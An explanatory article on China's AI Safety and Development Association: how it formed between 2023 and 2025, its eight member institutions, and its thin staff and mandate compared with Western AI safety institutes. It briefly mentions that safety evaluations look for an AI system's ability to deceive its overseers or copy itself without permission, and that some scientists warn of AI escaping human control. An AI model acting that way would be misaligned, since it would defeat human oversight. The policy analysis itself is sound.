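# The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA)

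## What an AI safety institute is and why China had none until 2025

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks. It debuted publicly in Paris in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence. In *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, the organisers called it "China's equivalent" of an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that works to reduce the risks of AI. The best-known people in the association are academics with wide foreign contacts, several of whom warn that the most capable AI systems could cause disasters or escape human control. It is unclear whether the association gives them a way to change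 what the Chinese state and Chinese companies do, or mainly speaks for China abroad.

### What the first institutes do

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute would test advanced AI systems, do basic research on making them safe, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

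Testing was the novel part. These tests, called "evaluations", are systematic attempts to find out what an AI system can do and how well its safeguards hold. Under the British plan, testers would check whether a system helps criminals and attackers, for instance with hacking or chemical weapons, and whether it harms society, such as through bias or damage to trust in institutions. They would also try to break the system's safeguards and check whether it has abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as the ability to deceive the people in charge or copy itself without permission.

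The institute had no power to act on what it found. The UK government stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. It could not compel companies to hand over their models, so it relied on pledges of "priority access" that the prime minister had obtained from the leading firms. Even so, OpenAI said in September 2024 that it had let both the British and American institutes examine its o1 model before release, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco after election*. In the same report, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, conceded that "right now, it's all voluntary".

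The British institute had a budget of £50 million a year and a staff of more than 100, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency with a long history of writing technical standards, so its job was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for identifying AI-generated content. It would also provide test environments for outside researchers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the press release that announced the institute, said the institute would also work with similar institutes in "ally and partner nations", a phrase that is unlikely to include China.

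Later institutes followed these two only loosely. The European Union's AI Office, for example, is a regulator that does almost no research, yet it represents the EU whenever the institutes meet. So an outsider who knows only that a country has an "AI safety institute" knows little about what that body can do.

### Ten members, and China outside

Raimondo announced a network of these bodies at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the network's founding document was a statement of intent that governments signed there. Chinese representatives attended the summit, but China did not sign the statement.

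The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to cooperate on research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting test results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development.

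They had already tried one joint test, in which experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, for its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method can noticeably change the result. This matters because two governments can test the same model in good faith and disagree about it. It is also a good practical reason to include every country with advanced models in such work.

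China was the biggest AI power that was not a member. Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. They came as individuals.

Why China had no institute and why it was not in the network are separate questions, and the guesses do not all address the same one.

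Some proposed explanations for the delay are domestic. In private comments to DigiChina, observers wondered whether bureaucratic friction had slowed things down or officials had no precedent for such a body. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Elmgren and Guest, two researchers on Chinese AI policy, suspected rivalry, because new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were both seeking the national title. They also thought prestige played a part. China wants to lead in AI governance and prefers to do so through the United Nations, and copying a format that London and Washington had invented might have looked like following.

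The organisers may also have wanted only "like-minded" partners. Some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting China even to Bletchley, and Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant again. Another possibility is that Chinese officials held back from creating an institute because they feared the embarrassment of building one on a Western model and then not being invited.

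Kenya and Australia were founding members of the network, although neither had an institute in November 2024 and Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. The network also had no written rules on who could join, and Adan and colleagues thought it was better seen as a gathering than as an organisation. So the lack of an institute cannot by itself explain China's absence from San Francisco, and the hosts' preferences probably mattered a good deal. Some evidence supports the domestic explanation for why China had no institute. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues reported that Chinese stakeholders in late 2024 still seemed to be debating what form an institute should take and who should lead it. But none of these explanations is confirmed, and it is unclear whether China declined to sign in Seoul or never had the chance.

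Without a Chinese safety institute, a British or American official who wanted to talk to "the Chinese side" had to work out which of the many Chinese organisations doing similar work mattered. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended one body for model testing, another for standards, and a university institute for international cooperation. A single Chinese contact point would therefore have been useful to foreign officials even if it had no laboratory and never tested a model.

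### Who makes AI policy in China

No single Chinese ministry is in charge of AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator and censor, comes closest to being the main rule-maker. It wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes and runs an algorithm registry that works almost like a licensing system. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for industry, and two of the association's eight members are MIIT think tanks.

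The Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms in 2021 under which AI should always remain under human control, and one of its vice ministers led China's delegation to Bletchley. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles the diplomacy. It issued China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and one of its vice ministers has addressed the UN Security Council on AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, has recently taken a larger part in AI governance, and Singer and colleagues thought it might be the department behind the association.

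Alongside these departments, China has state-linked research institutions, which have no exact Western equivalent. They include universities, laboratories and think tanks. Only some sit directly under a ministry, but the state funds, supervises or owns them all, and university presidents are generally Communist Party officials. Academics at these institutions are one of the main routes by which ideas reach the leadership. They have less freedom than independent critics, but their speeches are a weaker guide to official policy than those of civil servants. The association consists entirely of institutions of this type.

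### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers in this field try to distinguish the two. The UK government used "AI safety" to mean understanding and preventing harms from AI, and "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attackers. Britain has since renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that can easily be lost in Chinese translation.

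The word 安全 appears in both 国家安全 (national security) and 网络安全 (cybersecurity). When a Chinese document calls for AI 安全, the concern may be a model that slips out of human control, but it may equally be hackers, leaked data or politically unwelcome text. For example, China's 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) require providers to carry out 安全 assessments, which according to Singer and colleagues deal primarily with politically sensitive content. One of the association's members published a framework for AI 安全 in 2018, before today's international AI safety community had taken shape. The word alone is therefore poor evidence that an official shares the academics' fears, and the harms the official lists are much better evidence.

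Official language also regularly pairs 安全 with development. Balancing "development and security" is one of President Xi Jinping's core messages, and it would be odd for a Chinese body in this field to take up only one of them. At the Paris launch, Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, interpreted the balance to mean that security should create good conditions for innovation and that nobody should use it as an excuse to sacrifice development. His view is much friendlier to developers than that of some of his colleagues.

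The association takes its name from the pairing of development and safety. The Chinese name puts development first, and the English name puts safety first. Singer and colleagues suggested that this may be deliberate, with safety for foreign audiences and development for domestic ones. But the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University used both orders in its English report of the launch, one in the headline and the other in the closing paragraph, so it seems more likely that the name had not been settled. Either version commits the association to promoting AI as well as guarding against it, which the British institute's name never did.

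### How to tell leverage from representation

Leverage here means the ability to change what the state or a company decides. External representation means speaking for China to foreign governments, institutes and experts. An organisation can have both, but the evidence for each is different.

Signs that the association has leverage would include its own staff and budget, a legal mandate, access to companies' models, and policy changes that followed advice from its people. Lacking a legal mandate would not count for much by itself, since the British institute has no regulatory powers. A body that also had no staff, budget or models to test would be much weaker, with little to draw on except its members' reputations.

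Policy change is the most valuable sign of academics' influence and the easiest to misread. If an academic calls for stronger oversight of AI and a ministry announces some a year later, the ministry may have listened, or it may have wanted the same thing all along. The evidence is convincing when a rule contains a specific mechanism that academics had proposed, and more so when the rule requires a ministry or a company to give something up. General phrases about "risk" in a leader's speech are weak evidence.

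Representation is easier to observe. The signs would be publishing in English, holding events abroad or for foreign guests, and having a seat in international talks. The association did the first two almost at once. Its website was only in English when it first appeared, and it held its launch in Paris. In July 2026 it organised an evening workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes the association as "representing China" in its dealings with foreign institutes. A seat in talks where governments settle something is a stricter test, because it means much more than an invitation to speak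 on a panel.

Even many signs that the association represents China abroad would not show that it lacks leverage at home. Singer and colleagues argued that its real effect would come through its members and experts, who gained political capital from the successful launch and could use it at home. On this view, the academics gain influence in Beijing by speaking for China abroad. Singer and colleagues also suspected that the party backs the association mostly because it wants a part in global discussions, in which case the leadership already has what it wanted and owes the academics nothing more. If the first account is right, some signs of leverage should have begun to appear in the months and years after February 2025, whereas the second gives no reason to expect them.

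## How the association was formed, 2023 to February 2025

### The signatures of 2023

Some Chinese scientists publicly expressed worry about advanced AI well before anyone proposed a Chinese institute. In 2021 Gao Wen, the head of a large state laboratory, co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. He and his colleagues argued that AGI might keep improving itself until it far surpassed humans, and that without enough countermeasures the outcome would "inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, pointed out that Gao was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen most senior people in the Communist Party. So at least one scientist with these fears had access to the leadership, though he may not have raised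 them there.

In spring 2023, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who studies AI ethics, signed two texts by foreign campaigners. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American group that warns about superhuman AI, records both signatures. The first text was a March open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The second was a one-sentence statement published in May by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which put the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Other Chinese academics and business leaders also signed the May statement. Singer and colleagues think such signatures helped make AI safety a legitimate concern for Chinese policymakers, though a lower priority than economic growth.

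In October 2023 two other important figures, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that called on big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao, who may be the most respected computer scientist in China, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, during thirty years at American universities and then moved to Tsinghua. Xue is an expert on technology policy at Tsinghua. Soon after the paper came out, Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists signed the first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists.

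Signing takes little commitment, and none of these people signed on behalf of the government. But Yao, Xue and Zeng later became public faces of the association, so its leading figures had taken their position on AI risk before it existed.

### What Bletchley changed

The British government's summit in November 2023 focused mainly on severe risks from the most capable AI systems. China sent a delegation of academics led by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who had once been an AI researcher.

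China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced systems and promised to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Chinese officials could have quoted that promise with some justification a year later, when the network of institutes met in San Francisco without China.

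It is hard to tell from China's signature whether Beijing shared the fears in the declaration. The text imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained that other countries might exclude China from international rule-making. Sheehan therefore thought that China had plenty of reasons to sign even if its leaders did not believe the warnings of catastrophe.

Singer and colleagues trace the academics' push for a Chinese institute to Bletchley, where Britain and the United States announced theirs. They describe a small group with both government connections and foreign contacts that wanted its own body through which to join the new discussions.

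### From Bletchley to Venice

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, co-hosted an IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Yao and Xue took part, as did BAAI's founding chairman and his successor, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The participants called for "red lines" that AI developers should never cross. The head of Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers of large models, also signed the call.

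The first public support for a Chinese institute came in June 2024, at BAAI's annual conference. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, spoke on a panel about AI safety, and his remarks prompted several Chinese panellists to respond warmly to the idea. Singer and colleagues found no earlier sign that China might create such a body. Although this was only conference talk prompted by an American, it showed that Chinese experts felt free to support the idea publicly in Beijing.

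Yao was much blunter a few weeks later in Shanghai, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which Premier Li Qiang opened. He said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zhou Bowen, the new director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, agreed with Yao that research should shift urgently towards safety, but Gao Wen, despite his 2021 paper, described AGI as a distant possibility. Gao, Zhou, Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who is now a professor at Tsinghua, attended a frontier safety forum that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation working on AI safety, held at the conference on 5 July.

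Zhang and Yao were also among the conveners of the next IDAIS meeting, in Venice in early September. Tsinghua University reported the meeting on its website in *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), so the two were hardly acting without its knowledge. The participants asked states to set up domestic authorities that could detect and respond to catastrophic AI risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Developers would have to show these authorities that their systems were not crossing red lines. Such authorities would have much more power than the British institute, which had to ask companies for access.

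There was also private lobbying, but little is known about it. In August 2024 Sheehan reported rumours that key figures in Chinese AI were pressing for an institute and that the government was seriously considering one. He did not name them. Yao and Zhang may well have asked officials for something more modest than what they requested in public.

### The Third Plenum clause

Between the Shanghai conference and the Venice meeting, the party made its most authoritative statement on AI safety. The Central Committee's latest Third Plenum, a meeting held about once every five years to set economic and social policy, took place on 15–18 July 2024. In the official English version of its decision, the committee undertook to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translated this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."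 His version is more demanding, since regulation implies power over companies, which oversight need not involve.

The decision did not define 安全, which covers both safety and security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, pointed out that the official translators chose "safety", although translators of some earlier documents had preferred "security". The clause's position is a better guide to its meaning. It comes straight after a line on cybersecurity, in a passage on public safety that also covers disaster relief, food and drugs, and biosecurity, within a long section on national security. Sheehan concluded that the leadership was thinking of large-scale threats to the public. He was confident that it did not mean politically unwelcome content, because the decision deals with that elsewhere.

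Official commentary in the following weeks did not settle the matter. The explainer that accompanied the decision listed risks to jobs, to privacy and to "the norms of international relations", but did not mention AI escaping human control. A party study guide urged officials not to sacrifice safety for development. Then a senior official from Jiangsu Province wrote in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, in favour of research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable, which is much closer to what Yao had been discussing. The explainer has more authority than one provincial official's article, so the leadership probably had a broad set of harms in mind, of which runaway AI was at most one.

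The clause does not mention an institute, though some people in the field took it as a sign that one was coming. A system of supervision also needs somebody with power over developers, which the association has never had. In the account by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, which Xue Lan heads, he introduced the association in Paris as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and did not link it to the clause. He may have chosen the reference that foreigners would recognise. But by his account the association came out of China's foreign policy, and someone else would have to carry out the party's promise to supervise AI at home.

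### The rival bids

By the summer of 2024, several groups seemed to want to be named China's AI safety institute. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of possible partners for foreign institutes, suggested that some new bodies were positioning themselves for official recognition.

Zeng Yi moved early, announcing a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. Elmgren and Guest doubted that it was much of a hub for AI safety work in China, partly because its website existed only in English, and they noted that it had no close connection to the government. (The first objection would apply equally to the association's own site.)

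On 8 July several departments of the Shanghai government set up the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, a partnership between the governance research centre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a municipal centre that tests and certifies information security. On 3 September Beijing's city government founded the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance. It chose Zeng as director, which gave him a second candidate for the national title, this one with government backing. His deputy was Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Shanghai laboratory seems to have done little at first, as Concordia AI had found no news of any activity there by January 2025.

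Also in September, five months before the association's launch in Paris, Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations. One of his slides presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. The name is a word-for-word translation of the association's Chinese name.

That month, the Internet Archive first recorded a website with the same Chinese name. The site had a slightly different English title, "China AI Development and Safety Network", and named no people or organisations, according to DigiChina. Zeng is the most obvious candidate for its creator because he was using the name at the time, but no evidence links him to the site. Officials preparing an announcement, or someone hoping to claim the name first, could equally have created it.

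The name had therefore been chosen by September 2024, but in late October and early November policy experts in Beijing noted that there had still been no announcement. The cause of the delay is unknown. Sheehan had warned in August that several parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead on AI governance and that any new body would need a lot of consensus-building, which would be enough to explain a five-month gap. The organisers may also have been waiting for a suitable occasion, and the Paris summit was the next one to which China was invited.

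The member list looks like a settlement among the bidders. Neither the Shanghai laboratory nor the Beijing institute is a member, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory is, as are CAICT, where the Beijing institute's deputy director works, and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which employs Zeng. The bidders lost their separate claims but joined through their parent institutions, so the government did not have to name a winner.

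The list also contained few surprises for foreigners. In October 2024, Elmgren and Guest had named five Chinese bodies as the most promising partners. Four of them joined the association, counting Xue's institute as part of Tsinghua, and the fifth, a national standards committee, did not. The association brought together organisations already doing this work, without adding a new laboratory or team.

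### The launch in Paris

The association's website was online by 6 February 2025, when DigiChina examined it, five days before the launch event. Many of its links were broken. It listed ten experts without explaining what they did, named no director, and gave Tsinghua as the main contact. DigiChina found only a few references to the association on Chinese social media, but the summit's official list of side events already described it as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

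The launch took place on 11 February, the second day of the AI Action Summit. The association was the nominal host, but the organisers were Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a state-backed laboratory that Yao leads. Xue chaired the event and Yao gave the keynote. The organisers counted more than 60 experts, over 150 on-site registrations and an online audience of more than 140,000.

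Sources differ on the event's name. Singer and colleagues gave its title as "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", which closely matches the title of the six-point document that the association presented there. The Tsinghua organisers reported the theme as "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", which does not include safety. Both may be accurate, if the first was the title on the programme and the second was the theme for the day.

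The speeches were similarly mixed. Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, described China's AI plans and technical standards. Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory for AI applications and testing at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, talked about AI in farming, business and medicine. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, divided progress towards AGI into five levels, with consciousness as the last, and placed current systems between the second and third. Yao praised DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled the industry a few weeks earlier, and called for more international cooperation on risks.

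The two foreign speakers were more direct. Tegmark, who had helped start the conversation in Beijing the previous June, argued that powerful AI systems should have to pass safety tests before release, as medicines and nuclear plants do. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, said preventing a loss of control over AI depended on the few countries with the most advanced technology, and that a global network of safety institutes would be key.

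In Paris, an American gave the bluntest warning, and Yao, who had spoken of elimination seven months earlier, was much milder. But this is based on the organisers' own summary, and they may have softened what the Chinese speakers said.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security research centre at Tsinghua, promoted the association at a different event in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*, although her name was not on its website. She wrote that it had been "established with government support", and the Tsinghua organisers made the same claim, but neither named the ministry involved. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that state media had covered the launch extensively but that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association.

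Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, who led China's delegation to the summit, could have endorsed the association. He was a Politburo member attending as Xi's special representative, and he far outranked the vice minister at Bletchley. In his speech on 10 February he called for developing AI for good and improving global governance, and he invited developers from around the world to a conference in Shanghai later that month, according to *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) by Xinhua, the state news agency. Xinhua reported nothing from him about the association. A vice-premier need not mention every side event, and his presence does show that Beijing took the summit seriously, but one sentence from him would have settled whether the association had official backing.

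Some later sources misdate the founding, including the July 2026 edition of MIRI's collection, which puts it in June 2025, perhaps because Singer, Elmgren and Guest published the first detailed account in English that month. The website and the organisers' report both rule out that date. There may be no exact founding date, since no one has published a decree or a charter, and 11 February 2025 is best understood as the day the association went public.

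### A victory or a postponed decision

Singer and colleagues call the launch "a significant victory" for people who had long warned about catastrophic AI risks. They see it as the result of years of work by "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until officials adopt it. This view is persuasive because the same few academics appear at every stage, from the statements of 2023 to the platform in Paris, and their own institutes organised the launch. The association would probably not exist without them.

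We know what the academics wanted and what was announced, but there is no account of who in the government agreed to it, or when, or why. The academics may have persuaded officials that frontier risks were serious, or officials may have concluded on their own that China needed an institution it could name alongside those of Britain and the United States. Singer and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. If they are right, the association was a smaller victory for the academics.

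The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several of the side events in Paris, described the association as "not even a concrete organization" but a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. On this reading, the inclusion of nearly all the top institutions showed that none of them led on AI safety and that the government had not fully decided on its approach. The lack of an announcement in the autumn, the broken links and the absence of any minister at the launch fit this reading well.

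The network structure alone, however, is weak evidence of indecision. Canada, France and India had also built their counterparts out of existing organisations, and France and India had announced theirs only weeks earlier. The stronger evidence is that no part of the Chinese government claimed responsibility for the association.

Geopolitechs also acknowledged that Beijing might simply prefer the status quo. In that case, Beijing intended the association to be no more than a list of names, whereas an undecided government could still be expected to give it a director, a budget or a mandate once it decided.

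In August 2024, Sheehan wrote that if China ever created a body like the association, its mission, leadership and bureaucratic powers would shed light on what the government cared about. At its launch, the association's mission was to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. It had not announced a leader, and there was no sign that it had any bureaucratic powers. The Geopolitechs account better describes what existed in February 2025, while Singer and colleagues explain more about how the association came to exist.

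## The eight members, their resources and their ties to the state

The association's membership appears unchanged since its launch. In July 2026 the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University named the same eight institutions that the association's website listed in February 2025: two universities, three state-backed laboratories, an institute of the national academy of sciences and two ministry think tanks.

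The website also presented ten experts, many of whom hold senior posts at the member institutions. In October 2025 AI Frontiers published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up to the Carnegie study by the same three researchers. It named seven people as leaders of the association, and the table shows where they work. A dash means the article named nobody from that member, though some of the website's other experts may work there.

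| Member | Who backs or supervises it | What it brings | Leaders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Ministry of Education | Policy research, safety benchmarks, foreign contacts, the association's address | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Xu Wei, Fu Ying |
| Peking University | Ministry of Education | Academic research, including work on making AI systems do what people intend | – |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing city government and Ministry of Science and Technology | Model development, an annual conference with a safety forum, meetings with foreign scientists | – |
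| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city government | Model development, a testing platform, safety benchmarks | Zhou Bowen |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Shanghai city government | Research under Yao's direction, joint organisation of the Paris launch | Andrew Yao |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Chinese Academy of Sciences, which answers to the central government | Research on AI ethics and safety | Zeng Yi |
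| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Model testing, technical standards, an industry alliance | Wei Kai |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | MIIT | Industry research and probably the testing of AI applications | – |

Several of these institutions were doing the work of a safety institute long before they joined. According to the think tank IAPS, Shanghai AI Laboratory runs a widely used testing platform and has published a benchmark that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Foreign safety researchers such as Stuart Russell have spoken to Chinese audiences at BAAI's conferences. CAICT launched another round of safety tests in 2026, according to the title of ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

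All of this belongs to the members, however, and they could carry on with it if the association closed tomorrow. There is no sign that the association can assign them work, move money between them or see test results they want to keep private. The Carnegie researchers, writing in AI Frontiers, judged that it was not yet set up to do significant research, testing or policy work of its own. The members' capabilities are therefore a poor guide to the association's own, and the two are easy to confuse because the association's descriptions of itself stress its members' combined strength.

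No member of CnAISDA belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes most of the binding rules on AI. The national standards committee that the IAPS survey recommended as a partner is not a member either, although it wrote a voluntary framework that covers loss of human control. No companies are members, including the leading private developers. An academic who wants a binding rule changed or a model held back has to reach the regulator or the developer some other way.

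CAICT is the association's best available route to Chinese AI companies. It leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group of these companies, and IAPS thought this probably gives it a lot of influence over them. But CAICT had that influence before the association was formed, and it answers to MIIT, so the association can benefit from it only when CAICT and the ministry agree.

### Tsinghua at the centre

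The association's official address and phone number are at Tsinghua University, where four of the seven leaders in the table work.

The public events follow the same pattern. Four of the six Chinese speakers at the Paris launch (Xue, Yao, Shen Weixing and Tang Jie) were Tsinghua professors. At the Shanghai workshop of July 2026, three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua units: Xue's institute, Yao's computer science institute and the security research centre that Fu Ying leads. Yao gave the opening remarks. The three presenters who followed were Xue and Xu Wei, both from Tsinghua, and Xu Jia, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, another member.

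The fourth co-host, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, is not a member. It is a think tank that belongs to the state's foreign-language publishing group and specialises in how China presents itself to the world. It seems better suited to helping CnAISDA speak to foreigners than to changing what Chinese regulators or developers do, but one co-host of one evening event is weak evidence of CnAISDA's aims.

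Tsinghua's position makes sense because it is arguably the country's most prestigious university, it produces a great deal of research on AI safety, and a network with no office of its own needs a member to handle its correspondence. Yao also leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, so the two organisers of the Paris launch were the institutions of two Tsinghua professors who had been working together on AI safety since at least 2023.

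This arrangement makes the association look smaller than its member list suggests. Peking University matches Tsinghua in academic standing, but its only visible part in either event was sending people to the launch. If Yao and Xue stepped back, it is unclear who would have both the standing and the motive to keep the association going. But the association may have survived because one university dominates it. Eight institutions with equal shares and no secretariat could easily have stopped meeting after the launch.

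### Two think tanks from one ministry

MIIT is the only central ministry with two of its own think tanks in the association. CAICT is a natural member because it tests models, helps write standards and brings the industry together.

CCID's membership is harder to explain. IAPS did not include it in 2024 among the five institutions it considered the most promising partners for foreign safety institutes, and its main business is research on the electronics and information industries. Foreigners would also struggle to recognise it from one document to the next, because the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University translated CCID's name in two different ways in its report of the launch, and the association's website used a third.

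Hu Guodong, the director of an MIIT testing laboratory, spoke at the Paris launch. CCID belongs to the same ministry, and the organisers named no other speaker who could have represented it, so he was probably there on its behalf. If so, CCID's contribution is testing AI products in ordinary commercial use. This work is useful but has little to do with the disasters that worry Yao and Zeng.

MIIT may also have wanted more influence in the new body. With two of the eight seats, it is well placed to keep the association from publishing anything that embarrasses the industry it oversees. Or the organisers may have wanted someone to represent the "development" half of the name, which CCID does better than any other member. These explanations are compatible, and nobody involved has confirmed any of them. They all suggest that the organisers did not choose members only for their expertise in AI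 safety.

### Zeng Yi's institute stays outside

The most surprising absence is the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), whose name is closer to those of the British and American institutes than that of any other Chinese body in the field. The association's leaders include the institute's director, Zeng Yi, and his original deputy, Wei Kai, but it lists both under their other employers.

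Beijing-AISI may be absent partly because it is a city institute and CnAISDA is a national network. The website of the Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University, describes Beijing-AISI as "rooted in and serving Beijing". The similar laboratory that Shanghai set up in July 2024 is not a member either. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because BAAI also has the backing of Beijing's city government, and two other members depend on Shanghai's.

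It seems more likely that Beijing-AISI was left out because of its name, which already used the English abbreviation that foreigners associate with a national safety institute. If it had joined under that name, foreign officials would have had good reason to ask whether it, and not Tsinghua, was the real Chinese institute. Leaving it out while bringing in its two leaders avoided the question.

The association lost little expertise as a result. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organisation, lists Zeng and four colleagues as contributors under three institutions at once: Beijing-AISI, the Institute of Automation and a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment", meaning the control of AI systems far more capable than people. Much the same team can therefore work under the name of a member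 of the association or of a non-member.

It also means that Zeng, one of the association's best-known experts, does not need the association to work with foreign scientists. In late 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net) at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations. The Liu Chao Lab page on the event lists Zeng's titles at both the Institute of Automation and Beijing-AISI. Foreign scientists who want to work with him can go through either AIR Net or the association, which have similar names.

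### How the association is run

The Chinese name is more accurate than the English one. An "association" suggests officers, rules and perhaps membership fees, whereas the Chinese name describes a research network (网络). Fu Ying's centre also used "network" in its English translation of her Paris remarks, and the July 2026 description keeps "Association" in the title but describes the body as a "collaborative network".

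Nobody has announced a director. Just before the launch, DigiChina could not tell whether the association would have a secretariat. Eight months later, according to the AI Frontiers article, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

The lack of a Chinese website is the most revealing of the three. New organisations often wait for money and staff, but a university that can build a site in English can build one in Chinese within days. An association that wanted to influence Chinese officials, companies or the public would have good reason to do so. A few senior officials can invite Yao or Xue to a meeting without needing a website, but that does not help a company engineer or a provincial regulator who wants to know what the association recommends.

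Not much has changed since late 2025. The site was still online in April 2026, when MIRI drew on its "About Us" page. The July 2026 account of the Shanghai workshop mentions no director, secretariat or source of funds, but its list of aims is somewhat wider. At the launch, the organisers described the association mainly as China's side in talks with foreign safety institutes. By July 2026 they had added research on testing frontier AI and the promotion of safety standards. Members already do both, and Xu Wei and Xu Jia presented examples at the workshop. The wider aims would mean more if the association had its own staff to pursue them instead of relying on members to lend people.

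Fu Ying's position shows how loosely the association is organised. Her name was missing from its website in May 2025, although she had been promoting it since February. In October the Carnegie researchers called her its "primary public spokesperson" and then mentioned "other leaders" who appeared on the site. "Other leaders" could mean that the organisers had added her by then, or it could be loose wording. Nobody has announced a formal post for her.

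The informality probably suits everyone. As a former vice minister, Fu Ying carries weight with foreign governments, but Beijing does not have to stand by everything she says. She can also talk more freely than a serving diplomat about humans losing control of AI. But foreign officials cannot tell from the titles of Fu Ying, Xue and Yao whether a promise from one of them binds the association, let alone the government.

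### What "government support" amounts to

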